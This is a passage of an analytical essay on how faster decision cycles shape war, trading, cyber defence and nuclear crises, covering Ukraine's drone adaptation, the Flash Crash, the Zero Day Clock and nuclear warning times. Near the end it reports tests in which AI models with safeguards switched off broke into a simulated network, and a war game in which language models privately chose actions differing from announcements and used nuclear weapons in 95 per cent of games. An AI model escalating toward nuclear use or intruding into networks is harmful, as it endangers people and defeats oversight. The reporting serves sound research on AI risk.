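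Arquilla puts more weight on the limits of bombing itself. The US Air Force flattened cities in North Korea, and that war ended in a draw. It dropped more bombs on North Vietnam than the Allies dropped on Nazi Germany, and the United States lost that war. A 78-day campaign in 1999 helped persuade Serbia to leave Kosovo, though it barely damaged the Serbian forces hidden there. None of these campaigns used AI. Running out of targets isn't new either. O'Connor notes similar remarks by an American general in Korea and by a defence secretary during the war in Afghanistan.

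Iran also found a way to fight back without matching American air power. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites observers who stress Iran's cheap drone and missile attacks on economically vital targets, which raised the cost of continuing the war. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran* calls the air campaign tactically impressive, but notes that the strait was closed and Iran was retaliating across the region.

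The third explanation is that people had too little time to think and learn. The British defence institute RUSI argues that the campaign compressed human deliberation "to the vanishing point". Its evidence for this is thin because it relies on Cooper's remark about cutting processes to seconds, which doesn't show how long anyone spent deciding to go to war or choosing the war's aims. Lack of time also can't explain why the conflict was still unresolved in December, after the US government had nine months to change course.

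Haste may still have mattered at the beginning. In a single day the campaign killed Iran's leader and destroyed a school, and nothing learned later could reverse either. A slower start would have left more time to check the targets and perhaps to negotiate, although nobody knows whether leaders would have used that time. Judging by earlier wars, wrong aims and the limits of air power explain the stalemate better than haste does. Haste is a more convincing explanation for particular mistakes.

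Arquilla's account of Afghanistan in 2001 shows that an air campaign can change course when its early results are poor. The Taliban held out through several weeks of strategic bombing. Without bombing any faster, American aircraft then switched to supporting local fighters on the ground, and the Taliban government fell.

### Ukraine's faster countermeasures

In Ukraine, both armies have repeatedly had to make changes of this kind. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, divides the development of front-line drones between 2022 and 2025 into eight phases, most of them responses to the other side's actions. The table gives three exchanges from the study and a later one that David Axe describes in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank.

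| When | New method | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | Ukraine uses shop-bought drones to spot Russian columns 8 to 10 km away | Russia brings in jammers on trucks; by autumn Ukraine has added signal amplifiers and remote antennas |
| Early 2023 | Small drones with a live video link begin to strike targets directly | During 2023, jammers shrink from trucks to devices weighing 1 to 30 kg |
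| 2024 | Drones appear that receive commands through a fibre-optic cable, which jammers can't affect | Defenders turn to shooting down or physically blocking the drones |
| October 2025 | Russian vehicles advance in fog, which blinds ordinary cameras | Ukraine fits many drones with thermal cameras |

The last exchange took about two months. Russian vehicles began using the fog in October and broke through around the city of Pokrovsk in early November. Russia's advance peaked on 1 and 2 December at about 27 square miles a day, then slowed to four a day by the end of the month. Axe credits the thermal cameras. They probably helped, but Russia also had 35,000 soldiers killed or wounded in December, which could have slowed the advance.

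In the summer of 2025 Samuel Bendett, a drone specialist at the American research organisation CNA, estimated that the two sides were developing new drones and defences in cycles of two weeks to three months. The war correspondent David Kirichenko thought a few months was typical and a few weeks possible. According to *Innovation Under Fire* (Phachulia, 2026), work that would normally take years now takes weeks or even days.

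The cycle has probably sped up during the war, since the first exchange in the table lasted from spring to autumn. But the comparison is rough, because a two-week cycle may involve only a change of radio frequency, while the 2022 exchange required new equipment. Axe says the US Army's cycle takes three or four years and Ukraine's is 12 times faster, which matches the slow end of Bendett's range. At the fast end, Ukraine's cycle would be nearly 80 times faster, or more.

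Fast learning is easier in the drone war than in the campaign against Iran. A drone's camera often shows whether it reached the vehicle, and stopping the vehicle is most of what the crew wanted to achieve, so the crew quickly learns most of what it needs to know about whether the attack worked. Kirichenko says that developers stay in close contact with soldiers at the front. Ukraine also produced more than 2 million small attack drones in 2024, so it can waste a batch on a failed design without losing the war. In terms of the equation, the two armies have both shortened the delay and strengthened their response.

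AI is only part of the reason adaptation has become faster. Kostiuk and colleagues found that it mainly helps to process data, identify targets and guide drones, while people keep control of lethal decisions. Much of the faster adaptation comes from the way soldiers, volunteers and companies work together. Some phases remain slow. Ukraine began experimenting with fibre-optic drones in 2022 but struggled to produce them in large numbers, and Russia stepped up its own production in November 2024. Ukrainians told the researchers that training cycles can't be shortened, so it's best to start training people early. The researchers warn that tactical lessons can be out of date within weeks, which may be less time than it takes to teach them.

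An advantage gained this way may not last. Horowitz's *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum* credits Ukraine's continuing innovation with reversing recent Russian gains. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, likewise judged that Ukraine had regained the overall advantage in drones and that Russian gains were approaching net zero. It expected the fighting to become more mobile, but only until Russia's innovation cycle caught up.

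## Why competitors keep shortening their cycles: evidence from markets and cyber defence

Neither army in Ukraine could safely stop improving its drones while the other continued. Trading firms, AI companies and rival states face similar choices, and they may keep shortening their decision cycles even when all of them would prefer to go slower. Whether an agreement could stop them depends largely on what a side gains by speeding up alone.

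### A choice between two speeds

Suppose two rivals each choose between a slow cycle with full checks and a fast one with few checks. If both speed up, neither gains a lead and both make more mistakes. The table gives one rival's score for each outcome, where higher is better. The other rival faces the same choice with the same scores.

| Outcome for one rival | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
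|---|---|---|
| Both are slow | 3 | 3 |
| It alone is fast | 4 | 2 |
| Both are fast | 1 | 1 |
| It alone is slow | 0 | 0 |

The two games differ only in the score for speeding up while the other rival stays slow. In the prisoner's dilemma, speeding up raises a rival's score from 3 to 4 if the other stays slow, and from 0 to 1 if the other speeds up. Each gains by speeding up whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. In the assurance game, speeding up alone scores below 3 because the resulting mistakes outweigh the benefit of a lead. A rival that was sure the other would stay slow would do the same, and speeds up only for fear of being left behind.

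A competitor can do better by staying slow even if it isn't certain that the other side will too. Let q be the probability that the other side stays slow. In the assurance game, staying slow scores 3q on average, while speeding up scores 2q + (1 − q), or q + 1, so staying slow is better when q is more than one half. Verification, such as inspections that let each side see how fast the other is going, can raise q above one half for both sides, which makes staying slow the better choice for each.

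In the prisoner's dilemma, a competitor that speeds up has an expected score of 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1, where q is the probability that its rival stays slow. This is always one point more than it would score by staying slow. A rival with perfect inspections would learn only that the other side was slow and therefore easy to beat.

Inspections can still help in a prisoner's dilemma if cheating has consequences. A penalty of more than 1 point for speeding up would make staying slow the better choice whatever the other side did. In a long rivalry, each side can also threaten to speed up permanently if it catches the other cheating. The cheating side gains 1 point a round until it is caught and loses 2 points a round afterwards, so cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for more than about two thirds of the rivalry. But the threat is useless if a short lead is enough to settle the contest.

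### The US defence department's case for speed

The US government made an unusually direct case for a fast cycle in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), a memorandum that the department's head, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. He wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins", and that the department must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...". The memorandum doesn't define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend.

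The argument is that companies release better AI models so often that a force using models "months or years old" gives up much of what the technology offers. The United States has advantages in computing power, private investment and data from two decades of military operations, but they are worth little if approval takes years. Hegseth therefore ordered that the newest models be ready for use within 30 days of public release. Seven leading projects must also report every month on how fast they deploy AI and how long their operational cycles take.

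Some of these orders would shorten the feedback delay as well as the time to action. Hegseth wants developers to give operators tools and collect their feedback "within days not years", and he wants to judge the tools partly by their effect on missions. One of the seven projects is meant to speed up the exchange of lessons between simulations and operations. These measures partly address the worry that speed means acting without learning, and they resemble the close contact between developers and soldiers in Ukraine.

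Other orders in the memorandum would remove checks. It requires the department to eliminate "blockers" in areas including testing, evaluation and certification, and it creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law. If a thorough test of a new model took six weeks, it could not be finished within the 30-day target.

Hegseth takes the race as given. If America's rivals will speed up whatever America does, speeding up is the right choice in both games, because it scores 1 instead of 0. But in the memorandum he doesn't consider whether American speed might cause rivals to speed up. In an assurance game it could, since a public promise to race lowers the other side's estimate of q. Annett, in an analysis for the US National Defense University, notes that the emphasis on fast decisions also tends to make alignment with multinational norms a lower priority. Those norms are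 one of the few means rivals have of reassuring each other.

### The same prize, fourteen times faster

Nobody can measure rival armies' scores, so it is hard to tell which game they are playing. High-frequency trading, in which computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, is easier to study because exchanges record the time of every order.

In the best-known study, published in 2015, the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim compared a futures contract traded in Chicago with a fund traded in New York. Both follow the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Their prices move together over a minute or an hour, but not over a millisecond. When the futures price jumps, a fast computer can buy the fund before its price catches up and sell the futures at the higher price.

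According to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, the median price gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 in 2011. The profit from each gap stayed the same, because the size of a gap depends on how far one price has jumped, and traders' speed only determines who collects the profit. A firm that still needed 50 milliseconds in 2011 would usually have reacted too late.

This looks like a prisoner's dilemma. Each firm gained by buying faster equipment, whatever its competitors did, but together they spent more to win the same prizes. Faster equipment also couldn't have made the gap much shorter than it was in 2011, because light takes about 4 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to the New York area.

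Prices in the two cities came into line sooner, which is a benefit in principle, but a correction that comes 90 milliseconds earlier seems to help only the firm that makes it.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) counted races between traders. They used 2.2 billion messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from 43 trading days in autumn 2015. These messages include failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel, as NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges* explains. Ordinary market data contain only successful orders, so researchers can see who won but not whether anyone else was trying.

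Each share in the FTSE 100, the index of London's largest companies, had about one race a minute, or roughly 500 in a trading day. A race most often lasted between 5 and 10 millionths of a second. The races made up about a fifth of all trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses.

The average race was worth only about half a tick, or half the smallest amount by which a price can change. Ordinary investors pay for the races indirectly. A firm that offers to buy or sell at a posted price loses money when a faster firm trades against it before it can update the price, so it charges everyone slightly more to cover the loss. Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at about 0.005 per cent of the value traded, or 50 pence on a trade of £10,000. This would come to about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, though that figure is less certain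 than the London ones because it assumes that other exchanges have similar races.

Even if the six trading firms agreed to slow down, a seventh could buy fast equipment and win every race. Exchanges also have little reason to end the races, because they sell fast connections and data feeds to the firms that compete in them.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

Racing for small profits makes trading slightly more expensive. A more serious danger is that automated traders react to one another faster than anyone can follow, as they did in the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. The official account is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, the US futures and securities regulators.

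At 2:32 that afternoon, with prices already volatile, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, the same Chicago futures that Budish and colleagues studied. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion, and the company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. According to the passages of the official report that TraderPlanet reprints, the company left the sale to a program that aimed to make up 9 per cent of trading volume, regardless of price.

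A volume target makes a seller trade less when few others are trading, which seems cautious. That day, it made the program sell more, because fast-trading firms raised the volume by buying some of the contracts and reselling them to one another. The official report's "lessons learned", which Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprints, include a warning that high volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb a large sale.

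By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Regulators use the term "fundamental traders" for those who want to change their holdings and aren't trading in and out for a quick profit. These traders sold more than 80,000 contracts overall and bought only about 50,000, according to excerpts in Mother Jones (2010). Then the price fell by 12.75 points, a little over 1 per cent, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), testifying to the US Senate for the Chicago exchange, said that sales of just 1,100 contracts caused this drop.

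At 2:45:28 the exchange's software automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices stabilised and then began to rise. The fund company's program kept selling until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The price therefore recovered because buyers came back.

CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. It has an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the regulators' staff also concluded that a pause can let people reassess and algorithms reset. Five seconds is too short for anyone to have worked out what was going on, so the pause probably helped mainly by interrupting a chain of automatic reactions. Prices might have turned without it, and a single event can't prove otherwise, but they stopped falling almost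 exactly when the exchange paused trading.

The pause applied only to the futures. Buyers for many individual shares disappeared from about 2:45, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60 per cent away from the securities' values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* records that the exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades as erroneous.

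### Three ways to slow a market

| Measure | How it works | Time it adds | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | Stops trading after a sharp price move | Seconds or minutes, but only in an emergency | The everyday race for speed |
| Speed bump | Holds incoming orders for a fixed time | 350 millionths of a second at the American exchange IEX | A race between orders that all wait equally long |
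| Frequent batch auction | Gathers orders for a short interval, then trades them together at one price | Half the interval, on average | A long wave of selling |

After the Flash Crash, American regulators and exchanges tried out circuit breakers for individual shares. If a share in the S&P 500 rose or fell by 10 per cent within five minutes, trading in it stopped for five minutes. A halt of that length, unlike the five-second pause, gives people time to look for a cause.

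Choosing the right length for a trading pause is difficult. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising the regulators thought the five-second pause had worked well on 6 May but might be too short after a major news event. A halt can also make a panic worse if traders rush to sell before it begins. China introduced circuit breakers for its whole stock market in January 2016 and suspended them within a week, after they had ended trading early on two days.

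The exchange IEX has a speed bump at least 35 times as long as a typical London race, and it uses the delay to update some of its prices before a faster trader can take advantage of them. But if a speed bump delays everyone's messages equally, including those of firms trying to withdraw an old price, the fastest firm still arrives first.

Budish and colleagues prefer frequent batch auctions. Suppose an exchange runs an auction every tenth of a second, and one firm is 10 millionths of a second faster than its nearest competitor. The firm's lead matters only if news arrives in the last 10 millionths of a second before an auction, which happens about one time in 10,000. Otherwise both firms' orders reach the same auction, where the better price wins. In a letter to the US futures regulator, they added that batching should make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available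 at any moment. They also noted that continuous trading rests on the false assumption that computers and communications are infinitely fast.

Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading at short notice by 17 per cent. This supports batch auctions, but the figure was calculated from a market that didn't use them, so it leaves out any problems the auctions might cause. Traders would have to wait for each auction without knowing the price, and some might move to exchanges that still traded continuously. Auctions a tenth of a second apart would not have prevented the Flash Crash by themselves, because a program that ignored the price could still have sold in one auction after another for 19 minutes.

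All three measures depend on an authority that can impose them on everyone at once. An exchange that delays every order doesn't need the trading firms to trust one another. It also records what each firm does, so it can detect and punish cheating, which is enough to solve even a prisoner's dilemma.

Exchanges can also cancel some mistaken trades, but they don't always do so. Knight Capital had to bear its losses, two years after CME Group asked for uniform cancellation rules fixed in advance. Rival states have no exchange above them that can pause a conflict, and no one can cancel a missile strike. Some analysts therefore fear a "flash war", in which automated forces escalate as quickly as the trading programs did.

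### What the Zero Day Clock counts

Cyber defence also lacks a common authority, and its two sides have little to bargain over. In the earlier example of the security team and the intruder, automation saves the team three hours whether or not the intruder speeds up too, so the team should automate in either case, as in a prisoner's dilemma. But the intruder gains from every hour the defenders lose, so it has no reason to agree to a slower pace, and there would be no agreement for inspectors to verify.

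The most often quoted figures for attackers' speed come from the Zero Day Clock, a website by Sergej Epp, the security chief of the software company Sysdig. It measures the time from the publication of a software flaw to the first known attack that uses it. Zero Day Clock's *Methodology* gives the results by year. The last column here is the number of flaws multiplied by the share that attackers were using by the day of publication.

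| Year of flaw | Flaws counted | Median time to first attack | Share attacked by the day of publication | Number attacked by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 273 | 771 days | 19% | about 50 |
| 2020 | 359 | 231 days | 23% | about 80 |
| 2022 | 450 | 68 days | 34% | about 150 |
| 2023 | 505 | 5.3 days | 42% | about 210 |
| 2024 | 620 | 0.5 days | 48% | about 300 |
| 2025 | 483 | 0 days | 54% | about 260 |

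The method of counting exaggerates this fall, from two years to nothing, at both ends. The recent figures are too low because they can't include attacks that haven't happened yet. The table dates from May 2026, when even the oldest flaws from 2025 had been public for only about 16 months, so none of them could have shown a delay of 771 days.

The early figures are probably too high. For most attack dates, the Clock uses the day a flaw entered a catalogue, and the US government's catalogue opened only in November 2021. A flaw published in 2018 and attacked within a week could therefore appear to have gone unused for about three years. The Clock reduces this problem by taking earlier dates from a database of attack code where it can, but a database entry doesn't show when anyone used the code.

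The bias in the recent figures can make the median negative, as if attacks typically began before publication, even when the true median is positive. StackHawk (2026), a security company, acknowledges the bias but wrongly argues that it can't have this effect. Suppose attackers use four out of ten flaws before publication, one after a week and five after two years. The true median is about a year, but anyone who counts after twelve months will see only the first five attacks and get a negative median, because four of them came before publication.

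The Zero Day Clock's definition also varies between pages. Its methodology page requires a confirmed attack, while the site's description of itself on another page refers to the first working exploit, which is code that attackers may never use against a victim. The published numbers have changed too. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, gives the 2021 median as 84 days, and the methodology page now gives 68.

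Jericho (2026) objects in a blog post, *Zero Day Clock*, that the project of the same name covers only a tiny fraction of all known flaws, roughly 1.5 per cent by the project's own figure. The share is small because the project leaves out flaws that nobody is known to have attacked, so a median of zero doesn't mean that attackers use a typical new flaw on the day it becomes public.

The number of flaws attacked on or before the day of publication is a better guide than the median, at least from 2022, when the main catalogue was running, because later attacks on other flaws don't change it. That number doubled between 2022 and 2024 and then fell slightly, though part of the rise may reflect more thorough catalogues. Attackers have probably become faster, but by much less than the medians suggest. AI can't explain most of the fall in the median, which had already dropped from 771 days to 68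 by 2021, before language models could do much to help an attacker.

Defenders have more time according to Google's figures, which StackHawk cites. Among flaws first exploited after a fix was available, attackers used 12 per cent within a day of the fix, 29 per cent within a week and 56 per cent within a month. An organisation that installed every fix within a week would have closed most of these flaws before attackers used them. Faster installation would not have helped with flaws exploited before a fix existed.

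### Leaked passwords and slow approvals

On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that attackers now combine cheap AI models with tools that security testers built to probe their clients' networks. The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses these attackers used was new, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked before.

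According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, attackers usually got in through default or leaked passwords or carelessly configured systems. If so, ordinary good practice, such as changing default passwords, would have prevented nearly all of these attacks without a fast response, and the time between a vulnerability's publication and its exploitation had little to do with them.

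Organisations that neglect such basics now have less time to notice an intruder. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) warns that an attack can go from first entry to stolen data in minutes, too fast for a response that relies on people alone. Approval is the bottleneck here, as it was in the customs office. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, said an alert can arrive in seconds but the decision to take an important system offline "can still take an hour".

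The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) observes that defenders can't use AI the way attackers can. One likely reason is that defenders have to live with any damage their own software does to the network. A company could pre-authorise software to disconnect a single laptop, since a false alarm would only annoy one employee, but shutting down a payment system by mistake could cost as much as the attack.

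Roth's main advice is to give attackers less to reach, by removing every service, connection and long-lived password that nobody can justify keeping. This reduces the number of urgent decisions the defender has to make, but doesn't speed up any phase of the defender's cycle.

Defenders can also slow attackers down inside their own networks, where they set the rules as an exchange does for its traders. They can limit how many requests an account may make, which works like a speed bump. They can also plant false passwords that no legitimate user would touch, so an intruder who tries one wastes time and sets off an early alarm. These traps are well suited to current attack tools, which favour speed over stealth.

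Attackers have bottlenecks too. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* relays a Reuters report about an American company that contacted a group of hackers to give in to their demands. The hackers replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." AI had sped up their break-ins but not their ransom negotiations.

Basic security measures may not be enough for much longer. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every run they completed, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and the NCSC cautioned that the results don't show whether a model could evade a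 capable security team. But the NCSC added that many real networks may be less secure than the simulated one.

The NCSC now advises organisations to deal with flaws within hours instead of days, so good practice requires a shorter cycle. But a poorly tested fix can break the system it is meant to protect. Outages in the autumn of 2026 affected Microsoft services, banks and American air traffic control. TechRadar suggests that the cause was more likely companies and agencies rushing out updates to stay ahead of AI attacks than the attacks themselves, which many people blamed.

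## Nuclear crises: warning time, escalation and the case that AI buys time

A government that receives a warning of nuclear attack may have less than half an hour to find out whether it is real. If it fires missiles on a false alarm, it can't call them back the way a company can reverse a bad software update. Warning times were this short long before AI, which could shorten them further or give governments some more time.

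### Half an hour from launch to impact

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. In that time the country under attack has to detect the launch, judge whether it is real, get its leader and advisers on a call, reach a decision and send the order. It has to hurry because its own land-based missiles sit in known places, where an attacker can destroy them unless they are launched first. Strategists use the term "launch on warning" for firing these missiles before the incoming ones land.

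AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) puts the time for verifying an attack and weighing a response at roughly 15 to 30 minutes, or under ten if the attacker uses hypersonic weapons. The real procedures are secret, so the minutes in this table are only illustrative.

| Step | Detection 28 minutes before impact | Detection 9 minutes before impact |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the warning | 4 | 4 |
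| Assembling the leader and advisers | 4 | 4 |
| Sending the order and launching | 5 | 5 |
| Time left to decide | 15 | −4 |

In the second case the country can't launch before impact even if its leader decides instantly. If software cut the checking from four minutes to one, the leader would have 18 minutes in the first case and would still be a minute short in the second.

These hypersonic weapons are gliders that a rocket carries up and releases. They fly no faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they steer around sensors and defences, so the defender detects them late. The single-digit figure probably overstates the loss for the United States and Russia, whose satellites detect the heat of a launch, so both would still know early that something had taken off. But they would have to wait longer for radar to confirm it and, because a glider can turn, to learn where it was heading.

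Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that Soviet submarines off the East Coast could destroy the White House within six or eight minutes. That left a president six minutes to decide "how to respond to a blip on a radar scope".

### Thirteen days in October 1962

President Kennedy learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was building missile sites in Cuba. The crisis ended on 28 October, when the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove them. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) counts 43 hours of recorded meetings among Kennedy's advisers, about 170 times the 15 minutes in the table.

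Those hours changed the decision. On the first day, many advisers favoured bombing the sites, but within a week Kennedy had chosen a naval blockade. According to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the frantic early days, and the advisers later discarded them.

Kennedy had this time because nobody had fired anything. He had days to decide, until the missile sites were ready for use. But a leader with days to choose a policy can at any moment receive a warning that leaves only minutes to respond, and the danger of a mistake grows as forces prepare for war. The United States raised its alert to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest level, on 24 October, according to *Wormhole Escalation in the New Nuclear Age* (2020).

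Three days later a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week to respond to such an attack by destroying the missile site responsible. Kennedy held back, and Khrushchev gave way the next day. If the advisers' agreement had pre-authorised a machine to respond, the strike would have gone ahead.

### The alarm of 26 September 1983

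Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a bunker south of Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of monitoring Oko, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. A screen showed the launch of one American missile, then four more. The system rated the warning highly reliable. Relations with the United States were very bad, because Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board less than four weeks earlier.

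Petrov was under orders to pass a warning up the chain of command. Instead, he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He later said that a real American attack would have involved hundreds of missiles, not five, and that he didn't fully trust the new satellite system. Ground radar had detected nothing, though real missiles might not yet have come within its range.

By most accounts Petrov made this judgment within about five minutes. He told the BBC in 2013 that he knew he was right only after 23 minutes, when no missile had landed. Investigators traced the alarm to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

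The error began in the observing phase, and Petrov caught it in the analysing phase, before anyone had to approve a response. He had to decide long before he could know whether the warning was real. Faster processing would not have helped, since the computers had issued the false missile warning almost as soon as the satellite detected the sunlight that caused it. A second kind of sensor and his freedom to disbelieve the first did help.

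*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) argues that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning system. War might still have been avoided, since his superiors could have waited for the radar, but they would have had to decide under a deadline. Horowitz worries that countries with AI warning systems might employ fewer watch officers, or that automation bias might make a future officer in Petrov's position less willing to suspect an error. The software would also have to be trained on simulated attacks, because there are no real ones.

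Arithmetic supported Petrov's scepticism. Suppose a warning system gives one false alarm a year and a real attack comes once in a thousand years. Then only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If better software cut false alarms to one a decade, about one in a hundred would be real, and an officer should still doubt each of them. An attack is more likely during a severe crisis, so the officer has more reason to believe the same alarm at the time when a mistaken response would be hardest to contain.

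### From mutual fear to a "flash war"

In the late 1950s the American economist Thomas Schelling explained how two sides that want peace can end up shooting. In his example, a householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But each may fire because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

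The temptation depends on how much a country gains by going first. Let S be the harm it suffers if the other side strikes first, F the harm it suffers if it strikes first itself, and p the probability that the other side will strike. Waiting costs p × S on average and striking costs F, so striking does less harm when:

p > F/S

Suppose S is 100. If a first strike would destroy most of the enemy's missiles, F might be 40, and a leader who thought an attack more than 40 per cent likely would have a reason to strike first. If the enemy could still retaliate from submarines, F might be 95, and the leader would have to be almost certain of an attack. Crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking or escalating first, therefore depends on keeping F close to S. The formula counts only harm to one's own country, so it can show why a leader might be tempted to strike, but not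 that striking would be justified.

Fear on one side can increase fear on the other, because a country that sees its rival growing nervous has more reason to expect an attack, which raises p, its estimate of the probability of one. Given time, a radar report, a telephone call or the absence of an explosion can lower p again, but a leader who must decide in five minutes has to act on the first estimate.

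Some analysts fear a "flash war" between automated forces, a spiral like the Flash Crash that would move too fast for people to step in. The argument depends on four premises.

| Premise | What it requires | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Automated response | Forces on both sides fire back without a new human decision | Some missile defences can already fire by themselves; no country is known to let AI order a nuclear strike |
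| Shared speed | Both sides react faster than people can intervene | Plausible for drones, missile defences and cyberattacks, but not for troops who need days to move |
| Misreading | A system treats an accident or a defensive move as an attack | Warning systems have made such errors, as in 1983 |
| No pause | Nothing interrupts the exchange | Depends on rules that each side can set in advance |

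The closest thing to an automated nuclear response was Perimeter, a Soviet Cold War system. In the usual account, summarised by Horowitz, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no reply from the General Staff, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and send out the order by rocket. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. In 2009 the magazine *Wired* reported that one purpose was to calm Soviet leaders in a crisis. A leader who knew that retaliation would follow even if Moscow was destroyed had less reason to fire on an uncertain warning. By that logic, automation can give people time, but they have to trust a machine to recognise a nuclear attack.

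Speed alone doesn't make an exchange escalate. Suppose each automated strike provokes r further strikes on average. If r is 0.8, a single accidental strike leads to about four more, and then the exchange dies out. If r is 1.2, there will be about 38 strikes in the twentieth round after the accident. These numbers are the same whether a round takes a day or five seconds. But at one round a day, leaders have almost three weeks to lower r before the twentieth round, and at five seconds they have less than two minutes. Faster machines remove the chance for a leader like Kennedy to decline to hit back.

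A flash war would most likely start with conventional weapons. Horowitz describes how it could then affect nuclear forces that contain no AI. A government that fears losing a conventional war within hours may adopt launch on warning, or give commanders advance authority to fire, because it doubts its leaders will have time to decide later.

### What the war games tested

Since nobody has fought a nuclear war with AI, much of the evidence comes from games. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) is the only one of the main studies that reports a result about machine speed itself. In its war game about a conventional conflict, the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation. Players also changed their systems' level of autonomy to signal resolve. Giving machines more autonomy can look resolute because it removes the person who might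 hesitate, which also makes a pause less likely. A single game can show that speed may cause escalation, but not how often it would.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports two exercises from early 2023. The 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, advised a fictional nuclear power whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. The organisers randomly divided them into two groups. One received an intelligence estimate of how far the rival had adopted AI, and the other was told this was unknown. The rival followed a script that escalated over three rounds, from a crisis to limited strikes on the ally and then to attacks on early-warning radars and satellites.

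In the first round, each player picked three responses from a list of 24. The two groups didn't differ significantly, and in both, more than 60 per cent of players combined different kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military moves. CSIS takes this as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory, but with only about 15 people in each group, the exercises could have reliably detected only a large difference. CSIS also concludes that ignorance of a rival's algorithms makes escalation more likely once fighting has begun. The organisers varied what players knew about the rival's AI but not how fast they had to act, so neither result concerns speed.

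A much larger study, *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023), bears on Schelling's argument. It used a crisis game with 580 players to study how cyber weapons affect nuclear decisions. Schneider told The Record that in these games, groups of four to six people usually take roles such as head of state or finance minister and argue about what to do. Uncertainty and fear about cyber weaknesses in their own nuclear forces gave players no immediate incentive to strike first, although a country that fears hackers will disable its forces might be expected to use them while it can. Schneider and colleagues saw a greater danger in overconfidence about one's own cyber weapons, which encouraged attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Weaknesses in a player's own forces also encouraged delegation and automation, which is a slower route to the first premise of a flash war.

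Payne's experiment at King's College London used language models instead of human players. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and privately chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the actions on a scale hidden from the models, where 450 marked the first use of a nuclear weapon and 1,000 marked all-out nuclear war.

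Models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and none chose any of the eight concessions available. Only some of the scenarios set a deadline.

| | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 9 | 12 |
| Average length | 21.6 turns | 11.1 turns |
| GPT-5.2: median peak escalation | 175 | 900 |
| GPT-5.2: games won | 0% | 75% |
| Claude: median peak escalation | about 850 | about 850 |
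| Claude: games won | 100% | 33% |

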